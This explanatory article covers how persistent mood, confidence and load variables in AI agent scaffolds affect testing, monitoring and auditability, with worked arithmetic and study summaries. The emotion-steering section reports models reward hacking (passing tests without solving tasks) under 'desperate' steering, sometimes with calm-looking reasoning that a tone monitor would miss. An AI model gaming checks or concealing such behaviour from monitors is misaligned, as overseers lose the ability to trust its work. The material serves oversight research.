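# How persistent internal state variables in deployed AI agents affect oversight and auditability

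## What is a persistent state variable, and what do overseers need from an agent?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that gives it tools, instructions and stored records, and lets it act over many steps. An agent at a shop's help desk can look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer without a person typing each instruction. Some agents also have persistent state variables, which are values that carry over from one task or session to the next and can change what the agent does. Such a variable might be a number for mood, for confidence, or for how much work is waiting. These variables matter to people who test, supervise or investigate agents because they can cause an agent to handle the same request differently on different days, with nothing in the request to explain the difference.

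### The model and the scaffold

The language model in an agent consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. The model takes in text (the prompt) and produces text, and this leaves the weights unchanged. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists this statelessness among the weaknesses that agents inherit from their models.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers who use Claude models through the standard interface normally resend the entire conversation with each request. Developers can also write the earlier replies attributed to Claude themselves. A newer option, still in beta, lets the interface store the conversation between requests. A stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

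Anything that lasts longer has to come from the surrounding software, which engineers call the scaffold or sometimes the harness. The scaffold builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps the records. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, similarly describe an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffolds vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools available to the model ranged from 0 to 37, and that the agents used seven different strategies for compacting conversations that had grown too long. Compacting drops or condenses material, so what an agent carries forward depends partly on what a programmer decided it didn't need.

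*SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold more narrowly, as the fixed part of the agent outside the weights: the standing instructions, the code that routes tool calls, and the code that extracts an answer. This definition excludes the records that the code reads and writes, which matter most here. If nobody changes the weights or the code, any lasting change in the agent itself has to come through those records.

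A model can use a stored record only if the scaffold puts it back in front of the model. Many scaffolds fetch records by their similarity to the current request. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a question about investment advice may therefore not bring up the agent's safety constraints, even though they are in the store. Forty pages of notes have this problem, but a single number that the scaffold writes into every prompt does not.

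### State in two equations

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, a paper on the governance of agents that modify themselves, gives a compact notation. For an agent with a fixed policy it comes to two equations:

aₜ ~ π( · | uₜ, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the agent receives input uₜ, is in state xₜ and takes action aₜ. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible action, given the input and the state. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities, so the same input in the same state can lead to different actions. Feedback from the world, such as an error message or a customer's reply, is eₜ. The update rule M computes the next state from the current state, the input, the feedback and the action.

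Suppose the help-desk agent has a stored confidence value of 0.8. A customer asks for a refund on a damaged parcel (u), the scaffold writes the value into the prompt (x), and the agent pays at once (a). The accounts department then reverses the payment (e), and the update rule lowers confidence to 0.6. When the next customer sends the same message, the agent is now more likely to ask for a photograph before paying.

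An overseer sees only a projection of the agent's state xₜ, which Tallam writes as yₜ = O(xₜ). This projection may contain only logs, visible files and behaviour. Two different states can have the same projection, so agents that would act differently can look the same to the overseer. Tallam's main worry is that the whole state may change much faster than the visible part.

The notation is general enough to fit a thermostat, and proves nothing by itself. Everything depends on what a given agent holds in x and how much of it O lets through. (Tallam also counts the weights as part of x, which allows for agents that retrain themselves. Where the weights are fixed, M simply leaves that part alone.)

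### What the variables stand for and where they sit

A mood-like variable represents something like the tone of recent events. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, kept three numbers outside a small language model, for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant), arousal and dominance. The scaffold updated them from the wording of the dialogue and wrote them into the next prompt. In a preliminary check with one fixed prompt, changing only these numbers changed how assertive and conciliatory the replies were.

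A confidence variable represents how well the agent can expect to do. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that served a single operator over 23 days. Its software computed a confidence reading from 0 to 100. The reading rose when the agent's store held relevant past cases and when its recent work and tool calls had succeeded.

A load variable represents how much work the agent has on hand. At every cycle, Brady's scaffold supplied the length of the input queue and the number of overdue jobs.

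A variable's name may not describe what it measures. Subaharan derived the mood numbers from a word-list sentiment analyser and does not claim that they match anything psychological. The "pressure" reading in Brady's agent is a weighted sum of four other readings. Nearly half of it comes from "desperation", a score that rises when tools keep failing or when a safety filter blocks the agent's output. Token use against the budget, the nearest thing to workload in the formula, can add at most 4 points out of 100, so an overseer who took "pressure" to mean workload would look for the wrong cause.

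State can sit in several places, and they are not equally readable.

| Where the state sits | Example | What a reader can learn by inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Confidence 58 out of 100 | The value and, if the scaffold logs it, its whole history |
| A text file | "This customer prefers quick answers" | The wording, and each edit to it |
| A vector store | Past cases held as long lists of numbers, for retrieval by similarity | The original text, if the scaffold keeps it alongside; from the vectors themselves, very little |
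| The weights | Changes from further training on the agent's own work | Next to nothing, except through behaviour |

Numbers and text files are explicit state, which is stored outside the model in a form people can read. Stored vectors and changed weights are latent state. Tallam rates observability as high for the file in which an agent describes itself (1.00), medium for memory (0.55) and very low for weights (0.15). These illustrative scores are judgements, not measurements, but their order seems hard to dispute. Reversibility follows a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as faster and more easily reversible than changes to the model.

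Subaharan's and Brady's variables are plain numbers and are among the easiest to read. Anyone can see that the prompt contains "confidence 58%", but it takes an experiment to find out how much that text shifts the model's next decision, and the answer may differ from one model to another.

### Testing, monitoring and investigating

Overseeing an agent means testing it before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating after something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls these tasks validated deployment, runtime assurance and auditability in its companion report on agents. Each task depends on an assumption about the agent.

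Testers assume that an agent will behave in service as it did in testing. This assumption is reasonable if the agent resets after every task. The state is then always the starting state x₀, and the first equation reduces to aₜ ~ π( · | uₜ, x₀), where only the input varies. A tester can run one task fifty times, in any order or all at once, and treat the results as draws from the same distribution that customers will see. If the state carries over, the results hold for the states that the tester happened to visit. Brady's agent has five readings on a scale of 0 to 100, one of them computed from the other four, which gives 101⁴, or about 104 million, combinations in whole numbers. Many of these combinations are very unlikely to occur, and a tester could concentrate on the extremes, but the tests would still be weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in service than if it reset after every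 task.

Monitoring requires a known baseline of normal behavior. For an agent that resets, the baseline stays fixed, and the causes of its actions lie in the current task, where a monitor can look for them. When a variable persists across tasks, the same action may be routine in one state and alarming in another, and a monitor without access to the state can't reliably tell which. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that an agent which retains information across sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. It therefore calls for continuing checks, independent of the agent's own reporting, that the accumulated state still satisfies the properties the testers validated.

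An investigator has to assume that the surviving records are enough to reconstruct what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says these records should include the complete inputs to the model, logs from each component of the scaffold, the exact versions, and runtime settings such as the random seed. For an agent that resets between uses, that is nearly everything an investigator needs. The paper sorts causes into system factors, which stay the same across uses, contextual factors, which are specific to one use, and errors in the agent's own processing. A stored mood value is hard to classify because it is part of the system but changes between uses, though the paper acknowledges that the line between system and context can blur. If the scaffold wrote the value into the prompt, complete model inputs would at least record it, but they would not show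 how it came to be what it was.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that resetting an agent makes its past irrelevant, but other difficulties for oversight remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test can list all the action sequences open to a flexible agent, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. Both problems exist whether or not the agent carries state between tasks. An agent that resets can also come across half-finished files or sent emails from its previous task, so some information about its past can still reach it from outside.

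### Two opposed expectations

Carried state can be expected to hide the causes of an agent's behaviour. An inspector who checks the request, the code and the model version may find nothing unusual if the cause is an event from three weeks ago that survives only as a changed value. Kellogg, who builds such systems, describes in *Stateful Agents* how agents with identical weights develop differently depending on what each has taken in and kept. Even a visible value can hide how it arose, since a confidence of 40 may summarise hundreds of events and many different histories can lead to it.

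A named, logged variable could instead be expected to expose causes that would otherwise be scattered through text and weights. A long-running agent accumulates a history whether or not anyone summarises it. Brady's agent produced 24,035 entries in its cycle log, and a reviewer who wanted to know whether a run of failures led to an odd decision would have to piece the answer together from them. If the variable has a published formula, the reviewer can look at a single logged value and recompute it. In Subaharan's system, for example, the text of the replies is random, but a given dialogue always produces the same sequence of mood values. A tester can also set the variable by hand, run the task again and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

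Brady, who argues for such readings, acknowledges that they will miss strain in an agent that still produces clean output, because the software infers them from outward signs such as failed tool calls. There is some reason to take this limitation seriously. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions and alter what the model does, including how often it cheats on a task. These patterns follow the emotion relevant at each point in the text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of the assistant's state, but they can affect its behavior without being reflected in any number in the scaffold.

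The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different comparisons. An agent with a mood variable has one more thing that can go unnoticed than an agent that resets, but it may well be easier to understand than an agent that carries the same history in forty pages of notes. The hard case is an agent that has both. The variable could be a fair summary of the notes, or it could draw a reviewer's attention while the notes determine the agent's behavior. To find out which, someone has to change the variable while holding the notes fixed, then change the notes while holding the variable fixed.

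## How do mood, confidence and load variables work, and how far do they change behaviour?

A tester who changes a variable while keeping the notes fixed can learn from the result only if they know what computes the value and where the agent reads it. The arithmetic is simple, but the ways the value can affect the agent's actions vary more, and the size of the effect depends heavily on them.

### The exponential moving average

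A common update rule for mood or confidence is the exponential moving average:

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · mₜ + a · sₜ

Here mₜ is the stored value, sₜ is the new signal, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. A confidence variable might take a signal of 1 when a task succeeds and 0 when it fails. At a = 0.15, the scaffold keeps 85% of the old value and adds 15% of the new signal. It needs to store only this one number, rather than a list of past events.

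An event enters the average with weight a, and each later step multiplies that weight by (1 − a). The half-life h is the number of steps after which the event's influence has halved, so (1 − a)ʰ = ½. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln(½) / ln(1 − a)

For a = 0.15 this is −0.6931 / −0.1625, or about 4.3 steps. Small changes in a make a large difference to how long an event matters:

| Weight a | Half-life in steps | Influence left after 20 steps |
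|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | about 0.0001% |
| 0.15 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 82% |

The average is also noisy. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each task, independently of the others. Its confidence eventually fluctuates around p with a variance of p(1 − p) · a/(2 − a). At a = 0.15 and a success rate of 70%, the standard deviation is 0.13, about the same as for a plain average of the last 12 tasks. A fall in confidence from 0.75 to 0.60 may therefore be due to chance.

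Real designs vary the rule. *Emotional Plants* (Vekić, Salah and Akdag) connects potted plants to sensors and to a language model that speaks for them, and stores a mood made of pleasure, arousal and dominance. Each update moves the old mood towards the mood of the latest event by a fraction ω(1 − σ), where ω is the event's intensity and σ, the plant's "emotional stability", is 0.5. This is the same moving average, but its weight *a* changes with each event. An intensity of 0.3 gives *a* = 0.15, while an intensity of 0.9 gives *a* = 0.45, which nearly halves the influence of everything earlier in one step. A model call estimates the intensity, so nobody can calculate the half-life in advance. Some other designs add momentum, so that a value keeps moving for a while after the events that pushed it.

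A scaffold can also update mood without a formula. *Feeling First, Speaking Second* (Buscaroli and Tamburini, 2026) stores mood as a description in ordinary language, which a model call rewrites at every turn, for example from "Anxious" to "Terrified". Anyone can read the description, but the update has no weight or half-life, and because the call uses random sampling, repeating it may give a different mood.

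### From the stored value to an action

The scaffold can write a stored number into the prompt, compare it with a threshold in ordinary code, or use it to choose which model or tool handles the next task.

Subaharan's and Brady's systems pass the state to the model as text in the prompt. Vekić and colleagues compared raw mood numbers with verbal descriptions and found no significant difference in the sentiment of the plants' replies. Both formats may work equally well, or neither may have much effect. Other factors may also outweigh the mood. Buscaroli and Tamburini's agents first produce an unfiltered emotional reaction, then a reply that takes account of a plan, and in high-pressure scenes the plan could override the emotion.

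When the threshold is set in code, the model has no such latitude. The agent does one thing below the threshold and another above it, so a change of a thousandth can switch its behaviour. The model doesn't need to see the value.

A scaffold that uses the value to choose a model or tool might send a task to a larger model when confidence is low, or remove the payment tool from the list the model can call. Switching models can change much more than the programmer intended, because a different model may respond differently to everything else in the prompt, including the other state variables.

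### A worked example: the refund agent

Consider an invented agent that handles refunds for a shop. Its scaffold sends large refunds to a human whenever confidence is below 0.60. Confidence stands at 0.55 when a customer asks for a large refund, so a member of staff decides the case. The agent then completes another task successfully, and the scaffold updates the value with a = 0.15:

0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.6175

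The next customer sends an identical request. This time the agent approves it without involving a human, even though the model, the code and the shop's refund policy haven't changed.

One success is enough to raise the value to the 0.60 threshold from any starting point between about 0.53 and 0.60. An agent starting at zero would need six successes in a row to reach the threshold, and one starting at 1 would fall below it after four failures in a row. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks will cross the threshold repeatedly by chance, because 0.60 is less than one standard deviation below its average value.

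The type of task also matters. If the agent succeeded at telling someone the shop's opening hours, that is very little evidence of how well it judges large refunds. A single average mixes the two kinds of task, so the programmer has to keep a separate value for each to distinguish them.

Because the scaffold applies a threshold, the small change from 0.55 to 0.62 changes who makes the decision. If the scaffold had only written the number into the prompt, the change might not have affected the model's decision.

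### Two simulations that carry emotion forward

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small town of 25 agents, each with three stored numbers between −1 and 1 for pleasure, arousal and dominance. After each round of conversation, the system adds a small change to both speakers' values. For a slower update, the scaffold adds up importance scores for recent events, and once the total passes 150, the model reflects on the agent's memories and works out a further change.

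Between events, the numbers decay towards zero with a half-life of 120 simulated minutes. Each step of the simulation lasts 20 minutes, so the scaffold keeps about 89% of a value per step, like a moving average with a = 0.11 and a constant signal of zero. The runs covered 12 simulated hours, or six half-lives, so decay alone would leave less than 2% of the effect that a quarrel in the first minutes had on the numbers. But the agents also store memories together with their emotional impact, so a retrieved memory can make the quarrel affect an agent again after the number has faded.

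In one conversation from Fu and colleagues, a grocer and a pharmacist gossip about a possible mayoral candidate whom the grocer dislikes. Over four exchanges, the grocer's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, while the pharmacist's falls from 0.22 to −0.07. The scaffold then looks up the three closest matches among 264,705 speech clips that people had labelled for emotion. A model uses those labels, recent events and the agent's profile to write a short paragraph about the agent's mood, and this paragraph goes into later prompts.

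Fu and colleagues compared the system with an earlier design that had no stored emotion, and had three language models score the conversations. For agents running on GPT-5.2, the judges' scores for emotional continuity rose from 1.6–3.2 out of 10 to 6.5–6.7. For agents running on Grok, one judge scored continuity slightly lower than with the earlier design. Believability rose by 35–85% with GPT-5.2 but fell by 7–26% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the smaller model treated a description of an emotion as an instruction to display it.

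These scores mostly concern how the agents talk. The closest to a measure of conduct is a penalty for breaking social rules, scored from 0 down to −10. With GPT-5.2, the penalty went from −0.12 to −0.58 under the harshest judge, while another judge found no violations in either version. The stored numbers may not account for the whole improvement, because the new system also adds richer prompts and extra model calls. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of removing components one at a time, but with only one model and one judge. The direction of those effects is uncertain, because the caption of the results table defines each difference as full system minus reduced system but counts negative differences as wins for the full system.

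*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) came closer to measuring actions. Each agent in its simulated crowd has two stored mood numbers, valence and arousal, along with a fixed personality and six short memory notes that cover roughly the last 15 to 20 seconds. Every few seconds, a language model receives the agent's current mood and a description of what the agent can see and hear. The model returns a target mood, a facial expression, a gesture, a vocal sound and a way of moving. The scaffold then moves the stored mood halfway to the target.

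This is a moving average with a = 0.5, which has a half-life of one update. A mood can last longer than the formula implies, because the model receives the current mood as input when it picks the target. If, hypothetically, the target retained 80% of the old mood, each update would preserve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of it, and the half-life would be 6.6 updates. An auditor who read only the formula would miss this feedback loop.

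Durupinar placed 26 agents in a long, narrow lane and gave four at one end a very negative and agitated mood. Over 30 runs, alarm travelled down the lane at about one metre per second. Within 12 metres of those four, 97% of agents entered the range of values that Durupinar labels panic, compared with 15% in the band farthest away. When the agents could no longer perceive one another's expressions, the share of updates in that range fell from 60% to 9%.

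In an evacuation scenario, the alarmed share of the crowd peaked at 47% and settled at about 22% after the agents had reached safety, though individual runs ended anywhere from 0 to 76%. Setting a, the weight in the update rule, to 0.25 or 0.75 barely changed the average. The agents kept alarming each other, so the weight was a poor guide to how long alarm lasted in the group.

Durupinar also set the mood by hand and kept the rest of the prompt the same, with a harmless scene and an empty memory. When the agent had an anxious personality, a panicked mood produced a frown, agitated movement and a shielding gesture in all 40 samples. With a stable personality, the agent's face stayed neutral in every sample, but the mood still changed how it moved. It walked purposefully when the mood was panicked and strolled when it was calm.

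The prompts make an effect likely, though, because they tell the model to play a person in a crowd and to give its current feelings as much weight as its other circumstances. A refund agent whose prompt merely contains "confidence 0.55" has no such instruction. The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini in place of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the four agents that started out alarmed showed outward signs of alarm in 3% of updates, against 98% with Gemini, and none of the other agents in the lane entered the panic range in 20 runs. A scaffold that switched models according to a stored value could therefore strengthen or remove the effect of every other value it stores.

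### Load variables

Load can mean the number of waiting jobs, the money or computing budget already spent, or how much of the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) is full. Unlike mood, load often measures a real constraint, which may change the agent's behaviour even if the model never receives the load value.

Vekić and colleagues use a load threshold. When a plant's chat history reaches 16 messages, the scaffold can summarise it and keep only the latest eight. The model then has at most a summary of the older messages, which it previously read word for word. The message count can therefore affect the next reply without appearing in the prompt, because it determines what the model receives.

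The crowd simulation has a load-like variable called felt pressure, which measures how far an agent's actual speed falls short of its desired speed, averaged over time with the same kind of rule as confidence. The value goes into the prompt, and sustained high pressure can also make the agent fall without any decision by the model. Durupinar did not vary pressure on its own, and falls were rare in such sparse crowds, so the results don't show how far pressure changed the agents' choices.

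In the simulation, load did affect the other variables by delaying their updates. In one test, Durupinar asked for an update every 1.5 seconds, but the system managed only one about every 3.5 seconds, so a half-life of one update lasted more than twice as long as planned. A model running on a local computer handled requests one at a time and completed only about one update per agent in the whole run, too few to sustain contagion. The refund agent would have a similar problem. Its half-life of 4.3 tasks could pass in ten minutes on a busy morning or take two days in a quiet week, whereas moods in Sentipolis fade according to clock time.

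### Emotion inside the model: tone and decisions

A model might change its wording to match a mood and still make the same decisions. To separate changes in wording from changes in decisions, researchers have altered emotion-related patterns inside models without changing the prompt.

For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one direction in the model's activity, or emotion vector, for each word. Steering means adding such a vector to the activity while the model runs.

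Their preference experiment used 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between them in pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen in about 77% of pairings.

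That effect is large, but it was measured in stated preferences rather than actions. The researchers also applied the vector only to the words describing the activity, so the experiment is closer to making one option look attractive than to putting the agent in a good mood.

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by a shortcut that does not do the intended task, such as writing code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem. The technology news site The Decoder reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The rate varied from roughly 5% to 70% across the range of steering.

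The tone of the output did not reliably reflect this change. With stronger desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no emotion. With less calm, it cheated about as often, but with outbursts in capital letters. A supervisor watching for agitated language would have caught only the second case. Vekić and colleagues found a milder mismatch in their plants, whose stored mood agreed only moderately with the sentiment of their replies.

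In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, along valence, arousal and dominance, each on a scale from −10 to 10. They tested it on logic, mathematics, programming, story writing and harmful requests, then used it in an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and executing. All percentages below are relative changes.

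| What they measured | Setting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness of stories | Negative against positive valence | 23.3% higher |
| Coherence of stories | Dominance +3 against neutral | 33.6% higher |
| Probability of unsafe output | Valence −3 against neutral | 52.7% lower |
| Share of plans the agent could execute | Valence −3 against neutral | 33.2% higher |
| How often the agent revised its plan | Arousal +3 against neutral | 46.0% lower |
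| Overall success of the agent | Dominance +3 against neutral | 28.0% higher |

The first two rows cover writing, and the other four cover decisions or their results. Emotion had the least effect on the executing module, which mostly runs tools. That module attached a confidence score to each candidate answer, and the deciding module picked the highest-scoring one 42.4% more often, on average, under positive emotion settings than under negative ones. A threshold in code would have applied the scores the same way in every mood.

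When Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen features on the logic test, the variation fell by about 71%. This supports the view that the emotional content matters, and that the swings don't come from just any disturbance of the model's activity. The sizes of the effects deserve more caution, because several of the figures compare neutral with the best setting found on a curve, and picking the best of several noisy settings tends to exaggerate the gain.

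Pleasant moods were not consistently safer than unpleasant ones in the two studies. Desperation made Claude cheat more, but a mildly negative valence made Qwen produce less unsafe output and better plans. The safest dominance setting, +6, also made Qwen give more generic refusals, so part of that safety came from not answering. Many of Sun and colleagues' curves peak or dip near the middle of the scale, so testing only the two extremes would not reveal how an agent behaves in between.

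### What this means for a variable in the scaffold

In both steering studies the researchers imposed the emotion, so neither shows a model carrying a mood from one task to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude's assistant character and found no evidence of one held in persistent neural activity. They add that the model could track such a state in other ways, in particular by attending to the emotional content of earlier text that is still in its context window. After the session ends, a mood, like any other lasting change, can return only through something the scaffold saved, so the designer knows where to look for it.

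A line of mood text may also affect how the model processes a request further down the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two messages about a wedding anniversary party that differed in only one word, which described the marriage lately as either "hard" or "good". The difference persisted in the model's later layers and was pronounced just before the reply. In another test, changing a dose of Tylenol from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" pattern, so a bare number can matter when its meaning is clear. "Confidence 0.55" may not be clear enough. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often responded poorly to numerical emotion values in prompts.

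A scaffold might also place a calm mood value above a long transcript of failed attempts, which could still activate the patterns for desperation. Resetting the value to neutral would not remove those failures from the prompt. The refund agent's threshold avoids this ambiguity because code compares 0.6175 with 0.60 the same way regardless of what is happening inside the model.

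## Can a test of such an agent be repeated?

Two runs of the refund agent can end differently even if a tester sets its confidence to 0.6175 both times, because the model's output varies from run to run. A tester needs to know how large this variation is before attributing a change in results to a stored variable.

### Variation without carried state

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation in coding agents. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into twelve configurations and ran each on the whole set ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (full records of a run). Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature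 0, the model always chooses the most probable token.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 28.8% of the problems in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. A developer who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 3.6-point improvement.

Results on single tasks vary more between attempts than the average scores do. Another agent solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. Likewise, a safety tester who sees an agent handle a risky request correctly once has little evidence that it will do so on the next four attempts.

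Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, about as large as at the usual settings. The lower temperature only made runs diverge later. In one configuration, the median point at which two runs first differed moved from the 5th token to the 56th. One pair of runs at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

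The models Bjarnason and colleagues used are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, but newer agents' results also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make existing programs faster, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, although the ranking of its eight agents barely changed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores on scientific prediction tasks came from rerunning the same configuration, and the rest from differences between configurations. A strong agent can be more consistent on individual tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only sometimes on the other two.

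Testers can deal with this kind of variation by repeating the test, but they may need many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (the median in their data), a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. A difference of 1 point takes 36 runs.

Both of the paper's scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the prompt and only added to it, and every attempt at a task was independent of the others. The paper leaves the effect of compacting the conversation to future work. Its figures are therefore a baseline for agents that carry nothing from one task to the next.

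### Why the same input can give different output

At temperature 0, the remaining variation comes largely from arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round at each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

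A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units. How it splits them, and therefore the rounding error, depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together. These errors are tiny and change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so from that token onwards it was continuing a different text.

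Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across these setups of 9 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

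FP32 doubles memory use and running time. A compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. But users often can't choose the hardware, as Yuan and colleagues point out, and those who rent a model through an interface can rarely choose the number format either.

Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times on a single processor, alongside varying other questions, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed across runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This happens because a model calculates probabilities from internal scores, and the same disturbance to the scores changes a middling probability more than an extreme one. With two candidate tokens, a small disturbance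 δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

The disturbance comes from whatever else the machine is processing at that moment, so the provider's traffic can influence an agent's answer without appearing in the agent's own logs. If an agent resets, the effect ends with the task, but in the refund agent, a failure caused by a chance change in one token would persist into later tasks as lower confidence.

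### What carried state adds

Consider an invented agent with a load variable. It succeeds on 90% of tasks when load is low, as it is in a fresh copy, and on 60% when load is high. In service, it handles 30% of its tasks under high load. Its success rate in service is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81

A test that starts every task from the fresh state gives a result of 90%, which is 9 points too high. On 500 tasks, the sampling error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 points. Running the test ten times reduces this error to 0.4 points, and running it a hundred times reduces it to 0.13, but the 9-point gap remains because every run measures only how fresh copies perform.

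The law of total variance shows where the variation comes from. Let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let S be the state:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The average variance within a state, E[Var(Y | S)], is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.135. The variance between the two states' success rates, Var(E[Y | S]), is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.0189. The total variance is 0.1539, and load accounts for only 12% of it. A reviewer reading a list of successes and failures might well dismiss load as a minor influence.

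It becomes a major one if it lasts. Suppose the tester gives up on fresh copies and tests agents taken from service. If load changed at random from task to task, a test of 500 tasks would have a sampling error of about 1.8 points. But if load stays the same for the whole test, averaging over tasks reduces only the variance within a state:

0.0189 + 0.135 / 500 ≈ 0.0192

The standard deviation is now 13.8 points. Each test comes out near 90% or near 60%, and almost never near the 81% that customers get. To reduce the error to the fresh test's 1.3 points, the tester would need about 107 tests of 500 tasks each, or more than 53,000 tasks, with each test run at an unrelated moment in the agent's service.

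The numbers in this example are made up, but *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to real agents. These agents keep fixed weights and improve by rewriting stored material, such as prompts, skills or memory notes. Zeng and colleagues ran each improvement method at least eight times from the same starting point, for 1,030 runs in total, and tested each saved result repeatedly. Scores from repeated tests of the same saved material had standard deviations of 1.0 to 4.5 points. The true quality of the material from separate runs of the same method had standard deviations of 0 to 12.3 points. So agents with the same model, method and starting point can end up differing by much more than the noise of the test, although some hardly differ at all.

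Testers can judge one saved state by repeating the test enough to average out its noise, but to judge the design that produces such states, they also have to sample many of them. Published comparisons rarely include that sampling. Across 171 results from nine papers, the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, takes about 23 runs per method. With one run each, the top scorer among four methods is the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

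Their stored material is long text, written to raise a score, and a single mood value might produce a much smaller spread. Nobody appears to have measured this for mood, confidence or load.

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that testing an agent from a fresh start can overstate its performance. Five frontier agents attempted the same tasks twice, once in a clean workspace and once in a workspace where another agent had declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. On one set of coding tasks, success was 20.6 to 53.5 points lower in the inherited workspace, and the ranking of the agents reversed. The agents tended to accept the inherited work. In 59–88% of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

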